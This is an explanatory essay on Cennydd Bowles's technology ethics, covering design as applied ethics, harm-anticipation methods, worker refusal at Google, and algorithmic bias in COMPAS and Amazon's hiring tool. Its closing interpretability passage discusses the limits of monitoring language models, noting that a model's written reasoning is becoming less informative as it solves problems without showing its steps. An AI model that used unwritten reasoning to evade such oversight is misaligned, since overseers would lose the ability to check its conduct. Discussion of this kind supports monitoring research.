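# Cennydd Bowles on AI ethics, algorithmic harm and generative AI

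## Bowles's career and the premises of his ethics

Cennydd Bowles is a British interaction designer who became a technology ethicist. Interaction designers decide how software behaves when someone uses it, including what it asks for, what it hides and which option it selects by default. Bowles came to think that these decisions are moral ones. Since 2015 he has argued this to the people who make them, at first mostly about apps and social networks and increasingly about AI.

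Bowles took a physics degree and then a master's in information technology, where classes on human–computer interaction drew him from programming towards design, as he told Creative Bloq in *Cennydd Bowles on designing for Twitter*. He joined Twitter in May 2012 as its first design hire outside the United States, expanded its London design team to six people, and left in 2015. He says in an interview for All Tech Is Human's *Changemakers* that he became interested in ethics during his last year there. By his account, the industry was still taking credit for the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010, while powerful and ill-intentioned people were learning to exploit the same tools. He also thought Twitter had failed the targets of Gamergate, a harassment campaign of 2014 and 2015 against women in the games industry.

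By 2022 Bowles was a principal technology adviser at the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data-protection regulator, and a student of practical ethics at Oxford, according to AIGA's speaker biography, *Cennydd Bowles*. He spent the first half of 2024 at Elon University in North Carolina as a Fulbright Visiting Scholar. Fulbright's profile, *Cennydd Bowles*, describes his research subject there as anticipatory ethics, the attempt to identify a technology's moral effects before anyone builds or releases it. In late 2025 he announced in *Exit Interview #2* that he was leaving product design to study deception and morality in AI.

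*Future Ethics* made Bowles's name as an ethicist. He published it in September 2018 through NowNext Press, which shares its name with his studio, and wrote it for designers, product managers and software engineers. Its nine chapters cover algorithmic bias (systematic disadvantage to a group in a system's outputs), persuasive design, personal data, computer vision and listening devices. Later chapters cover surveillance, encryption, autonomous weapons, software's energy use and job losses to automation, with the moral status of machines and superintelligence near the end. The book appeared four years before ChatGPT, and the AI in its chapter headings mostly recognises, sorts and predicts. Its arguments are more general, and Bowles has kept using them.

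### Technology is not neutral

Bowles starts from a dispute between two views of technology, which UXPA Magazine's *How to Build A Better Future (Book Review)* summarises. Instrumentalists hold that a technology is a neutral tool, good or bad only according to its user. Determinists hold that technology is powerful enough to shape society and culture. Bowles accuses Silicon Valley of switching between the two as it suits: "technology will change the world, but if the world changes, don't blame us". He adopts mediation theory from the Dutch philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, according to which people and technology produce the world together and neither fully controls the other.

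He put the idea more bluntly in a 2019 talk, *Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles at SustainableUX*. He argued that a gunman can kill, and that a gunman is a "hybrid actor" made of a person and a weapon, which can do things the person alone could not. He therefore accepts only up to a point the slogan that people, not guns, kill people. Whoever designs the weapon helps determine what the pair can do, even though someone else pulls the trigger.

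Bowles extends the claim to data, borrowing the information scholar Geoffrey Bowker's phrase "raw data is an oxymoron". He shows two charts of deaths in the Iraq war. A designer at the *South China Morning Post* drew the figures as red columns hanging down like dripping blood. Andy Cotgreave, who works with the charting software Tableau, turned the columns the other way up, coloured them blue and wrote a headline about the fall in deaths. Both charts use the same numbers, so the striking contrast between them supports a claim about presentation. Evidence of bias in the data themselves would have to come from how people collect and label them, which the charts don't show.

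### The bridges of Robert Moses

His main example comes from *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, a 1980 essay by the American political theorist Langdon Winner. Robert Moses, the official behind many of New York's roads and parks from the 1920s to the 1970s, built about two hundred low overpasses across Long Island's parkways, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb. In Winner's account, Moses made them low to keep out buses, so that poor and black New Yorkers without cars could not reach the public beach he had built. Bowles retells the story as fact and concludes that if a racist policy can be built into an inert bridge, it can certainly be built into software.

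The evidence for the story is thinner than its fame suggests. The German sociologist Bernward Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, traced it to two conversations reported in Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. Sidney Shapiro, one of Moses's engineers, said that Moses had told him to build low. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had noticed the height of the bridges while driving, measured one with a yardstick and inferred the motive; he told Caro about it almost half a century after the event. Joerges found no earlier source for the intention. He also pointed out that parkways across the United States barred buses and lorries, that a railway and ordinary roads already served Long Island, and that higher bridges would have cost a great deal. He still called Moses a "structural racist" and an "undemocratic scoundrel".

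Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell University, began with similar doubts in a 2017 article, excerpted on the history site Bunk as *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)*. NYC Urbanism's *Robert Moses' Low Parkway Bridges* reports that he accepted that the ban on buses was meant to keep parkways attractive, and that Moses's low bridges followed earlier ones in Westchester County. He then compared the heights of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the time, and found that Moses's were substantially lower, according to Planetizen's *Robert Moses, Robert Caro Back in the News*, which draws on a *Washington Post* fact-check.

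That result weakens Joerges's claim that Moses did only what other parks officials were doing. It leaves the motive open, since low bridges also cost less to build. The bus ban is ambiguous evidence too. It made low bridges unnecessary for keeping buses out, but a later official could lift a ban far more easily than raise the bridges, so Moses might have built them low to keep buses out permanently. Shapiro's account is plausible, and perhaps more likely than not given Campanella's measurements, but Bowles tells it with more confidence than the evidence supports. He also says the bridges denied buses access to the beaches, which is doubtful because there were other roads.

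In the second-edition preface to *The Whale and the Reactor*, Winner (2020) stands by the story, though he now places the bridges over the Long Island Expressway, a different road that Moses built alongside the parkways. He adds, reasonably, that whatever readers conclude about the bridges, the example can prompt them to look for political artifacts elsewhere.

Bowles's premise does not depend on the Moses story and may be stronger without it. In that story, a man deliberately uses the design of bridges to exclude people. Joerges calls this the "design-version" of Winner's thesis and separates it from softer versions, in which objects fix social relations without anyone having planned it. Bowles needs a softer version, because he thinks the technology industry has mostly done harm without meaning to. Joerges's paper contains a more suitable example from the French sociologist Bruno Latour,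 an automatic door closer that works against small children, the very old and anybody carrying parcels, though nobody need have intended this.

The disputed history still supports his argument if the bridges are treated as only part of the explanation. Jones Beach stayed white although other routes led to the coast. Moses had vetoed a railway branch to the beach, and in 1951 he himself wrote that the 80-cent one-way fare was sending low-income families to crowded Coney Island instead. Roads, fares and policy all contributed, probably along with prejudice, and Verbeek's theory describes that kind of case rather well.

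The premise that no technology is neutral is not grounds for condemning any particular technology, because it applies equally to vaccines and spyware. But it does mean that a company can no longer answer a complaint by saying that it only made the tool.

### Design as applied ethics

If tools shape conduct, then designing a tool means making a choice about other people's conduct. Bowles writes that "Design is applied ethics" in the slides for another 2019 talk, also titled *Future Ethics*. His clearest example is razor wire. Its designer asserts, knowingly or not, that a person's right to property matters enough to injure someone who ignores it. Bowles thinks the designers of most products, though the products are less dramatic, also make a claim about how people should interact with a device in future, and so with each other, and set aside thousands of other futures. He told All Tech Is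 Human that "all design involves futures, and all futures involve ethics."

"Claim" is a strong word here, since a designer who leaves a tick-box in its usual position may be asserting nothing. But the argument still works if the designer has only chosen one option among several for people who had no part in the choice, and can fairly be asked for reasons. On this reading, many design decisions, like much of ordinary conduct, have only trivial ethical importance, and the skill lies in noticing the ones that matter.

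It also raises the question of who is accountable. Modern products depend on layers of hardware, operating systems, platforms and code libraries from different suppliers, and Bowles says this dilutes responsibility until everyone can blame someone else. His rule is that the company closest to the user is accountable for the whole service, including what its partners do with customers' data. This has the merit that someone is always accountable. But it is hard on a small firm that builds on a large supplier's system and cannot inspect it, and applied alone it would place too little responsibility on the supplier. Bowles admits it is a "tough gig" and replies that the industry's pay and power justify it.

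### Unintended and unforeseeable

Bowles thinks a lack of intent doesn't excuse companies that cause harm, though he usually believes them when they offer this common defence. In the SustainableUX talk, he describes how British officials in India offered a bounty for dead cobras. People began breeding cobras to collect it, and when the officials cancelled the scheme, the breeders released their now worthless snakes, leaving more cobras in the wild than before. The officials didn't intend this, but they could have asked how somebody might make money out of the bounty.

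In the book, Bowles writes that "unintended does not mean unforeseeable". A maker can cause harm that nobody wanted but that the maker could have predicted with reasonable effort. This is a typical case of negligence, and a negligent person can deserve blame without any malice. Bowles finds little malice in the industry's record but "plenty of negligence".

His best evidence that companies could do more, given in the blog post *From unintended to unconsidered*, is that product teams forecast how millions of users will affect their servers while saying that nobody can imagine the social effects of a service that size. Following a suggestion in *WIRED*, he proposes replacing the phrase "unintended consequences" with "unconsidered consequences", since most companies have not tried to foresee them.

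The comparison is stronger evidence that the will to predict harm is missing than that the ability exists. Server load is a single quantity with years of past measurements, and forecasters find out quickly when they are wrong. Harm to a neighbourhood or an election has no agreed unit and may take years to appear. In *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, Mustafa Suleyman (2023), a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, goes further, arguing that the computing pioneers Alan Turing and Gordon Moore could never have predicted social media or cyberattacks, and that makers soon lose control of where their inventions go.

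He is surely right about Turing. But decades and many other people's decisions separate Turing from social media, while Bowles is mostly talking about a team that will ship a feature next month to users it already knows. Harassment on a network open to strangers was easy to foresee. Foreseeability comes in degrees, and blame should shrink as the chain of events gets longer. Bowles concedes that anticipation will miss some harms and says that catching a few is better than not looking. That concession makes his premise harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because a model with thousands of possible uses resembles Turing's computer more than it resembles a subscription form. Joseph Reagle takes a similarly qualified view in *Digital complicity*, arguing that the creators of a technology can be complicit in a harm without being mainly responsible for it, but that the consequences may depend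 on chance and the creators' responsibility can look tenuous.

People who foresee a harm still have to decide what to do about it. Carmakers, for example, sell cars knowing that some of their customers will die on the road. In the podcast episode *28. Future Ethics with Cennydd Bowles*, Byford and Bowles (2019) discuss the doctrine of double effect, which philosophers have long debated. Under this doctrine, a person may sometimes cause harm as a foreseen side effect, if the harm is not the aim and the good at stake is important enough. Deciding whether it is important enough requires one or more theories of right and wrong.

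### Duty, consequences and character

Bowles uses the three dominant families of theory in modern moral philosophy. Deontology makes ethics a matter of duty. Its central figure, Immanuel Kant, held that people should act only on principles they could want everyone to follow, and should never treat others merely as means. Under utilitarianism, the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, or the least suffering, overall. Virtue ethics concerns character, and whether a choice fits the kind of person one ought to be. *Future Ethics* introduces deontology alongside persuasive design, utilitarianism alongside personal data, and virtue ethics alongside machines that watch and listen. Bowles also turned the three theories into four test questions for design teams.

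Bowles treats the ethical theories as lenses and asks readers to use all of them. The designer Paul Robert Lloyd, a friend who read early drafts, gives an example in his review, *Future Ethics by Cennydd Bowles*. Bowles had offered him a free copy, either digital or as a paperback that Amazon would print and deliver, and Lloyd boycotts Amazon. He judged the paperback slightly better on consequences, because he was more likely to read it. He judged the digital copy better on duty, given what happens when everyone orders from Amazon, and the paperback better on character, since he was willing to admit the choice in public. He took the paperback and remarked that the theories often raise more questions than they answer.

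Bowles does not hold the three in equal regard. In the SustainableUX talk he worries that a test based on public embarrassment is a weak basis for moral action. He also objects that utilitarianism seems to require arithmetic before every decision and is open to the tyranny of the majority. If 99 per cent of a population wants to exile or execute the other 1 per cent, a utilitarian must at least consider it. He raises no similar objection to Kant. Years later, reviewing his semester at Elon in *American impressions*, he wrote that he had struggled to teach utilitarianism because "I disagree with its primary assumptions". His students also tended to disapprove of it, which he attributed to his own bias showing.

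Utilitarians have answers to both complaints. Most of them treat the theory as a standard for judging acts and recommend everyday rules for making decisions, so people don't have to calculate the effects of everything they do. Utilitarianism also differs from majority voting because it considers how much each person is affected. The terror and death of the 1 per cent would normally outweigh whatever satisfaction the rest got from it. Bowles could reply that a right should not depend on the result of that calculation. This is the main disagreement, and it is much older than computers. It does not undermine his case about negligence, since a person can have a duty to look out for harm without believing that only total happiness matters.

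Using several theories creates its own problem when they conflict, as they did over a paperback. The method provides no way to choose between them, so a team under commercial pressure can pick whichever one permits the launch. Bowles suggests that a company's stated values can break the tie, but the company wrote those values and can rewrite them.

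## His methods for designers: foreseeing harm and refusing to build it

Bowles wants designers to look for harm at every stage of a project. In his 2019 SustainableUX talk, he goes through a design process he admits is oversimplified, from the first brief to the final tests, and suggests methods for each stage. He borrowed several of the methods from other designers and philosophers.

### From the first brief to the final tests

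Bowles begins by expanding the list of stakeholders. Business textbooks tell managers to identify the people who can affect a project, such as colleagues, regulators and partners. Bowles adds the people whom the project can affect. His example is Airbnb, which he thinks serves hosts and guests very well while harming their neighbours, who get new people next door every few days, suitcases on the cobbles at four in the morning, a weaker community and higher rents. Economists call such harms externalities, because they fall on people who neither make the product nor use it. Bowles would also list abstractions, so a team at Facebook might aim to protect democracy or press freedom. This is harder to apply, because the team can ask neighbours what is wrong but has to decide for itself what protecting democracy requires.

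Designers often write personas, which are profiles of imaginary users with goals and motives. Bowles's "persona non grata" is a profile of someone who would use the product to do harm, such as a harasser, a hacker or a terrorist, and the team tries to make that person fail. This works for deliberate abuse, but it would have done little about Airbnb's effect on rents, which even well-behaved guests can push up.

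When the team is generating ideas, Bowles suggests building a "provocatype", a prototype meant to start an argument. Two Dutch designers, Marcel Schouwenaar and Harm van Beek, made one for energy companies. It is a public charging station, about two metres high, for a future with many electric cars and too little electricity. Drivers plug in, tap an identity card and turn a knob to ask for a quick or a full charge, and a column of lights shows the queue calculated by an algorithm. The designers also made the cards. A doctor's card gives top priority, with a warning that unauthorised use is punishable. A card for someone on probation caps the energy and puts its holder low in the queue.

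The designers weren't recommending any of this. A written specification might have mentioned "priority access" without anyone objecting, but someone holding the two cards would find it hard to miss that the station ranks people by social standing. A provocatype's weakness is that it directs discussion towards harms its makers have already imagined. Fiction can make harms similarly visible to the general public, and Byford and Bowles discuss the television series *Black Mirror* as an example.

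Bowles wants designers to make hidden processes visible. The Toyota Prius has a screen that shows energy moving between the engine, battery and wheels, and drivers learn from it to use less fuel. He imagines a similar screen on a free, advertising-funded device that runs a home. It would show which data go to advertisers and let the household withdraw some of them, such as biometric data. Before the device collected anything sensitive, the user would have to write "I agree" by hand. This deliberately breaks the usual rule that an interface should require as little thought as possible.

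For the next stage, criticism, Bowles recommends the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, in which designers approach a system as if they did not know which place in it they would occupy. He also takes the idea of a "designated dissenter", a team member whose job is to challenge the team's assumptions, from Eric Meyer and Sara Wachter-Boettcher's book *Design for Real Life*. If a form asks for marital status, the dissenter might play somebody in the middle of a messy divorce who demands to know why the company wants this. The role rotates, because colleagues soon learn to work around a permanent dissenter.

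At the end, the team uses statistical methods to check its training data for bias and tests the product with people from vulnerable groups, who in Bowles's view suffer many of technology's harms. He would also bring activists into the studio, because they know things that a colleague playing a part can only guess. But by this stage the company has spent most of its budget, and acting on their objections is expensive. Bowles partly avoids this problem by having them try the provocatypes too.

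### The four tests

During criticism, the team also asks four questions about any decision that worries it:

- What if everyone did what I'm about to do?
- Am I treating people as ends or as means?
- Am I producing the most happiness for the most people?
- Would I be happy to see this as a front-page story?

The first two questions come from Kant, the third from utilitarianism and the last from virtue ethics. Bowles applies the first to a manager's request that a subscription renew automatically unless the customer switches this off. He treats this as a deceptive pattern, an interface that misleads people into choices that profit the company. If every company used every such trick it could, people would trust their devices far less, so the designer has a reason to refuse. He applies the second question to large data-driven companies, where he thinks staff gradually come to see users as experimental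 subjects and as a way to hit targets.

The first question also counts against one of his own ideas. If every app demanded a handwritten "I agree", people would probably soon write it as thoughtlessly as they now click, so the friction would work only while few apps used it.

### An illustration: the dating feature

Bowles taught these ideas at Elon University in 2024, in a master's elective called Ethics in Interactive Media. The course began with cases such as the Ford Pinto, Ring doorbells and the COMPAS risk-scoring software, and ended with methods for anticipating harm. For one assignment, the students played Meta's ethics committee, and Bowles posed as a product lead proposing a dating feature in which AI infers romantic interest.

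This invented example illustrates how his methods might apply. An AI records whom people message and whose photographs they linger on. When it infers that two people like each other, it tells them both.

The people affected include the two users, their current partners, colleagues who have to work together after an awkward notification, and anyone whose family might see the screen. A young man who has told nobody that he is gay could be in serious danger if his father picks up his phone. The persona non grata might be a stalker who messages a woman constantly so that the system infers a mutual attraction.

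The happiness test could well favour a launch. If the feature brings together 10,000 couples in a year and exposes 100 people's secrets, it passes unless one exposure does more harm than a hundred couples' happiness does good. Someone who considers that exposure can lead to violence or homelessness may decide that it does. But Meta has no easy way to count exposures, though it can easily count couples, so in practice the product lead will have figures only for the benefit.

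Asking about ends and means leads to the opposite conclusion, at least if Meta switches the feature on by default. Meta would then be using people's private feelings, which they never agreed to reveal, to make its product more popular. Asking both users for permission would answer much of this objection, though their partners would still have no say.

The results of the other two tests depend on how the product is described. "Help willing people to find each other" is a principle that everyone could follow. But the same product could be described as "infer people's private feelings from their behaviour and act on them", which not everyone could do. If every company did it, people would start to guard their most ordinary behaviour, and the data would become useless. The front-page story might likewise be about a wedding or about the young man, and the people with most to hide are the least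 likely to talk to a reporter.

So a committee that trusted the happiness test could approve what the means test forbids. The disagreement is still useful because it shows that most of the trouble comes from the system guessing users' feelings. Users could instead name the people they like, and the system could tell them only when the choice was mutual. This would produce fewer matches, since some people would never dare to name anyone, but it would not reveal feelings that users had not declared. It would also be a different product from the one the product lead proposed, and the committee would need the authority to insist on it.

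### Foresight and fast development

Bowles's *New talk* summarises the themes of *What Could Go Wrong?*, a talk he gave at the University of Washington in spring 2024. He regards the choice between regulation and practitioner ethics as a false dichotomy. This fits his 2019 advice to designers that regulation was certain to come and that people who understood the technology perhaps had a duty to help shape it. Regulation and practitioner ethics are both useful, because a law can compel a company that doesn't care and a designer can catch a harm that no legislator has heard of.

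The talk also covered AI red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails, and how companies could improve it. Red teaming resembles the persona non grata, except that a real person plays the role and tests a working product.

Bowles's third theme was that lean and agile development "remain thorns in the side" of practical technology ethics. Teams that work this way release something small, measure how people use it, and revise it in short cycles, so they find out what a product does by letting users experience it. This is fine for a confusing menu, which the next version can correct, but no later version can make a father forget what he saw. An agile team could reply that a small release limits the damage and reveals problems that nobody would have foreseen. That is a good answer for harms that appear quickly in the team's own data, but not for harms that don't, such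 as rising rents in a neighbourhood.

Bowles has continued to teach foresight. UX London's *What could go wrong?* (2025) describes a workshop in which he drew on strategic foresight, practical ethics and science fiction.

Some critics of anticipatory ethics say that discussing the dangers of powerful future AI repeats AI companies' advertising and draws attention away from people whom existing systems already harm. Others say that nobody can reliably predict a technology's effects, because they depend on how people and institutions adopt it. Early writers on the internet, for instance, expected it to trap people in filter bubbles, but the reality was more complicated.

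The philosopher Seth Lazar answers that anticipatory ethics doesn't require predicting how everything will turn out. Ethicists can take a plausible extension of today's systems, assume that today's institutions stay roughly the same, and ask which features would make particular harms more likely. He calls the range of futures that people can understand this way the technological horizon. The Dutch charging station is a good example of such conditional reasoning. If electricity is scarce and most cars need it, something will have to decide who charges first. This is not a prediction that such a future will arrive, so it does little to promote it.

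Lazar argues that foresight works because discrimination by machine-learning systems has done less damage than the academic literature might have led people to fear, and he credits the researchers who warned about it early. This is plausible but hard to confirm, because a successful warning and a false alarm can look the same afterwards. He also thinks even radically transformative AI may be foreseeable, since it will probably resemble current systems and come from the same companies. Bowles's methods have a shorter reach, since a team can list the people affected by a dating feature much more easily than those affected by the language model behind it.

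### Whether guidance changes decisions

A team can foresee a harm and go ahead anyway. The best-known experiment on ethical guidance for programmers is discouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body for computing, on 63 software-engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined joining a company as lead developer and responded to 11 short dilemmas, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

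The researchers told 34 students and 56 professionals only that the company had strong ethical standards. They told the other 29 students and 49 professionals that its culture rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version of the code. The code made no statistically significant difference to any of the 11 decisions among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which engineers wrote software that detected an official test and cut pollution only during the test. Among the professionals, 21 of the 49 who had seen the code said they would write such software, as did 21 of the 56 who had not.

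The experiment's groups were small enough to hide a modest effect, and the answers were about imaginary decisions. The comparison group had also heard that the company cared about ethics, so the experiment measured what the code added to that. Bowles's methods differ from a code because a team carries them out together, on its own product, over weeks. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics* therefore doesn't test the designated dissenter or the provocatype, but it is a warning about the four questions, which a team could easily put on a wall and ignore. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) cites the result and recommends moving from codes of conduct to ethical deliberation, which is closer to what Bowles has in mind.

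When McNamara and colleagues asked students whether they had recognised any news stories, 19 mentioned the Volkswagen scandal. None of the 19 would write the cheating software, while 12 of the other 44 would (p = .013). The researchers suggest that showing developers how their decisions resemble notorious ones may help. Students who follow the news may differ in other ways, so the story may not have changed their minds. But the result fits Bowles's belief that people need something concrete to stimulate their moral imagination.

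Engineers at Volkswagen did see the problem and objected to their managers, but the managers went ahead and the engineers did not take their concerns to the authorities. Help with noticing harm would not have been enough there. In an early 2025 blog post welcoming a collection of 100 ethical design methods, including a couple of his own, Bowles acknowledges that "tools on their own aren't enough" and that companies also need policies, processes and sometimes brave conversations about which values come first.

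### Reasons to refuse

Those conversations are often about money. In another post from early 2025, *The business case caveat*, Bowles describes helping a client persuade senior managers to support responsible technology. He supplied financial arguments about lower risk, new revenue and reduced costs, but warned that a company that justifies ethics entirely by profit has no grounds to object when someone proposes a very profitable harm: "didn't you just say money's the point?" He therefore adds appeals to duty, personal integrity and the company's mission, along with the front-page question, which he now calls the Sunlight Test.

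His reasoning is sound, and it explains why he won't rely on the business case alone. But a moral reason affects the outcome only if someone with power accepts it, or if the people who accept it can make it hard for those in power to refuse.

In 2019 Bowles thought technology workers could refuse to build harmful technology because they were hard to hire and replace, and nothing got built if they stopped working. His leading example was Project Maven, a Pentagon contract with Google whose results could have aided drone strikes. Thousands of employees signed an open letter against it and a handful resigned. Google did not renew the contract, and in 2018 it adopted AI principles in response to the outcry, according to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025). Data Center Dynamics reports that Google promised to avoid weapons, as well as surveillance "violating internationally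 acceptable norms".

Bowles was at his most confident in *The talent race is also an ethical race* (about 2021), which concludes that where a company's culture is rotten, "talent walks". He cites a Salesforce survey in which 79 per cent of American workers said they would consider leaving an unethical employer. He also cites former Facebook recruiters, who told CNBC that the share of software engineers accepting the company's job offers fell from about 90 per cent in 2016 to 50 per cent in 2019, after a series of scandals. The recruiters' figures are better evidence because they concern what people did, though engineers may also have turned Facebook down because competitors were offering more.

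Three years later he was less sure. Larry Swanson's notes to a July 2024 episode of his podcast *Content + AI* list as a topic employees' power to influence ethical decisions, "albeit diminished recently". Technology companies had laid off about 260,000 people in 2023 and were still cutting jobs, and employees have less influence over an employer who can easily replace them.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reports that Google removed its vows on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making them. That July the Pentagon chose Google as one of four AI companies to work on national security, according to Albon (2025) in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In April 2026 Google announced a contract for classified military work. 王 (2026), in *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* ("I am ashamed of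 my work"), relays a BBC report that the contract allows "any lawful government purpose". It excludes domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons only where they lack appropriate human oversight and control.

Employees objected again. The researcher Alex Turner lobbied senior colleagues and drafted a framework of limits for government contracts. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, senior managers insisted that Google would not give in, but nobody evaluated the framework and the company quietly signed. Turner left. Collins (2026) reports in *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* that a Google director also left, and Biddle (2026) describes the engineer Sofia Liguori's resignation in October in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. Google replied that it reviews such contracts consistently, gives staff safe ways to raise concerns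 and forbids retaliation, but Liguori said that people there were afraid to speak.

Google gave way to its staff in 2018 and overrode them in 2026. Layoffs may be part of the reason, but Google would also have lost business to its rivals by refusing, since OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and others signed similar contracts. The pledge was the kind of stated value that Bowles would use to break ties, and Google deleted it when it became inconvenient.

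Workers still have some influence. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, reports that Liguori helped force Google to reverse its position on gagging former staff. Sum, Konvicka and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of Tech Labor*, interviewed 44 people organising technology workers in the United States and found that growing insecurity had spurred unionisation, partly in protest at unethical practices. Layoffs may therefore give engineers a reason to act together, even as they weaken an individual engineer's threat to leave, although interviews with organisers cannot show how often organising succeeds.

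## The 2023 essays: bias, explanation, privacy and moral machines

Until 2023 Bowles wrote mostly for people who build technology. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, he wrote four essays for the general readers of ethical.net, a website about ethical alternatives to mainstream products. The essays are short and introductory, and they contain most of his arguments about how AI systems make decisions and whether people should trust them.

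### Biased records and rival definitions of fairness

In *Artificial intelligence: who owns the future?*, Bowles argues that a system trained on historical data will tend to repeat the past. For example, a developer might use data on arrests, sentences and reoffending to predict which criminals will offend again. If police and courts have treated some communities more harshly, the system will learn that pattern and recommend continuing it, while appearing neutral because it is "just numbers and code".

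Bowles says this is "precisely what happened" with COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score defendants' risk of reoffending, though he adds that the findings are contested. He cites a 2016 investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and checked whether police arrested each defendant again within two years. They counted anyone who scored 5 or more on the tool's 1-to-10 scale as flagged. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants. It made the opposite mistake more often with white defendants, giving low scores to 48 per cent of white reoffenders and 28 per cent of black reoffenders.

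Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that the tool was fair because a high score meant much the same for both races. ProPublica's own figures support this. They show that 63 per cent of flagged black defendants reoffended, as did 59 per cent of flagged white defendants.

Both sides had their arithmetic right, as an invented example shows. A tool assesses two groups of 1,000 people. In each group, it flags 70 per cent of the people who go on to reoffend, and 70 per cent of the people it flags go on to reoffend.

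| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 350 | 140 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged people who don't reoffend | 150 | 60 |
| Everyone who doesn't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 30% | 7.5% |

A non-reoffender in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in Group B, although the tool catches the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its warnings are equally reliable. If *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders caught and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then the share of non-reoffenders flagged is *c* × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *p*/(1 − *p*). Only the last factor differs between the groups, and it is 1 for Group A and 0.25 for Group B.

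A developer could raise the tool's threshold for flagging people in Group A until it flagged only 7.5 per cent of the group's non-reoffenders, or about 37 people. If 70 per cent of flagged people still reoffended, the tool would catch only about 87 of the group's 500 reoffenders instead of 350. The higher threshold would probably make warnings more reliable, so the tool would catch more than 87. But a warning would then mean something different in each group, and the tool would treat some people with the same estimated risk differently depending on their group.

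In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Chouldechova proved that these criteria cannot all hold when groups reoffend at different rates. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) contains a related proof, with exceptions for equal rates and perfect prediction. Neither exception applied in Broward County, where 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants in ProPublica's data reoffended.

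Those rates are too high. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had kept too many reoffenders in their two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 per cent. The mistake also affects the 63 and 59 per cent figures that support Northpointe's reply, but it barely changes the error rates on which ProPublica based its accusation.

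The proofs strongly support Bowles's conclusion that reducing bias means "choosing which biases to erase and which to accept", and that computers are badly placed to choose. COMPAS is weaker evidence for his other claim, that the system learned racism from the records, because ProPublica measured the tool's outputs and did not establish what caused them. In the invented example, the gap appears even if the records are accurate. If Broward's police arrested black people more readily for the same conduct, every figure above has the same bias, because the reporters counted arrests and not crimes. Choosing a different definition would not correct this. A court would need better records or have to stop treating an arrest as proof of an offence.

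His recruitment example illustrates learned bias better, though he gets some details wrong. Bowles writes that Amazon scrapped a hiring algorithm in 2015 because it marked down candidates from all-women's colleges. Dastin (2018) reports in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* that Amazon had noticed the problem by 2015 but only disbanded the team by the start of 2017. The models had learned from ten years of CVs, mostly men's. They penalised the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and downgraded graduates of two women's colleges. Amazon's engineers neutralised those terms but couldn't rule out bias through other terms. The models already favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

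Amazon also had reasons other than bias for closing the project. The tool often recommended unqualified people, and some of its results were almost random. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. Bowles infers that Amazon had "historically overlooked women", but the CVs may show only that fewer women applied, which would be enough to produce the same bias without any past discrimination by Amazon.

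Bowles later set his students at Elon University an essay on whether it is ever acceptable to release an algorithm known to be biased. Chouldechova's result makes "never" hard to defend, because where groups differ, every imperfect tool is unfair by some reasonable definition, and so is the judge or recruiter it would replace. The developer would have to say which unfairness remains, who bears it and whether the existing process is worse.

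### Decisions without explanations

When an AI system treats someone unfairly, that person needs to know why it made its decision. Bowles thought in 2023 that the only explanation most systems could offer was the numerical weights inside a neural network, which are "meaningless in isolation". AI was already influencing who got loans, jobs and medical resources. He therefore saw a fair case for keeping it out of decisions about lives and livelihoods until it could explain them.

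Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, can now say much more about those numbers. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report that individual neurons in language models are predictable and that a short description can often capture what one does. One example is a neuron for Colorado that is occasionally used for tornadoes. Anthropic, which makes Claude, has trained the model to translate its internal activity into readable text.

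No one can yet fully explain how a model reaches its answers. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to aim for a full explanation but now favours work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Smith and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The translations into text help Anthropic monitor its models, but they are not reliable enough to be the main defence. A model's written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

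These tools mostly serve a model's developers. A person refused a loan wants to know which facts counted against her, and whether correcting one would change the result. A chatbot can easily write her a paragraph of reasons, but they may have little to do with why she was refused.

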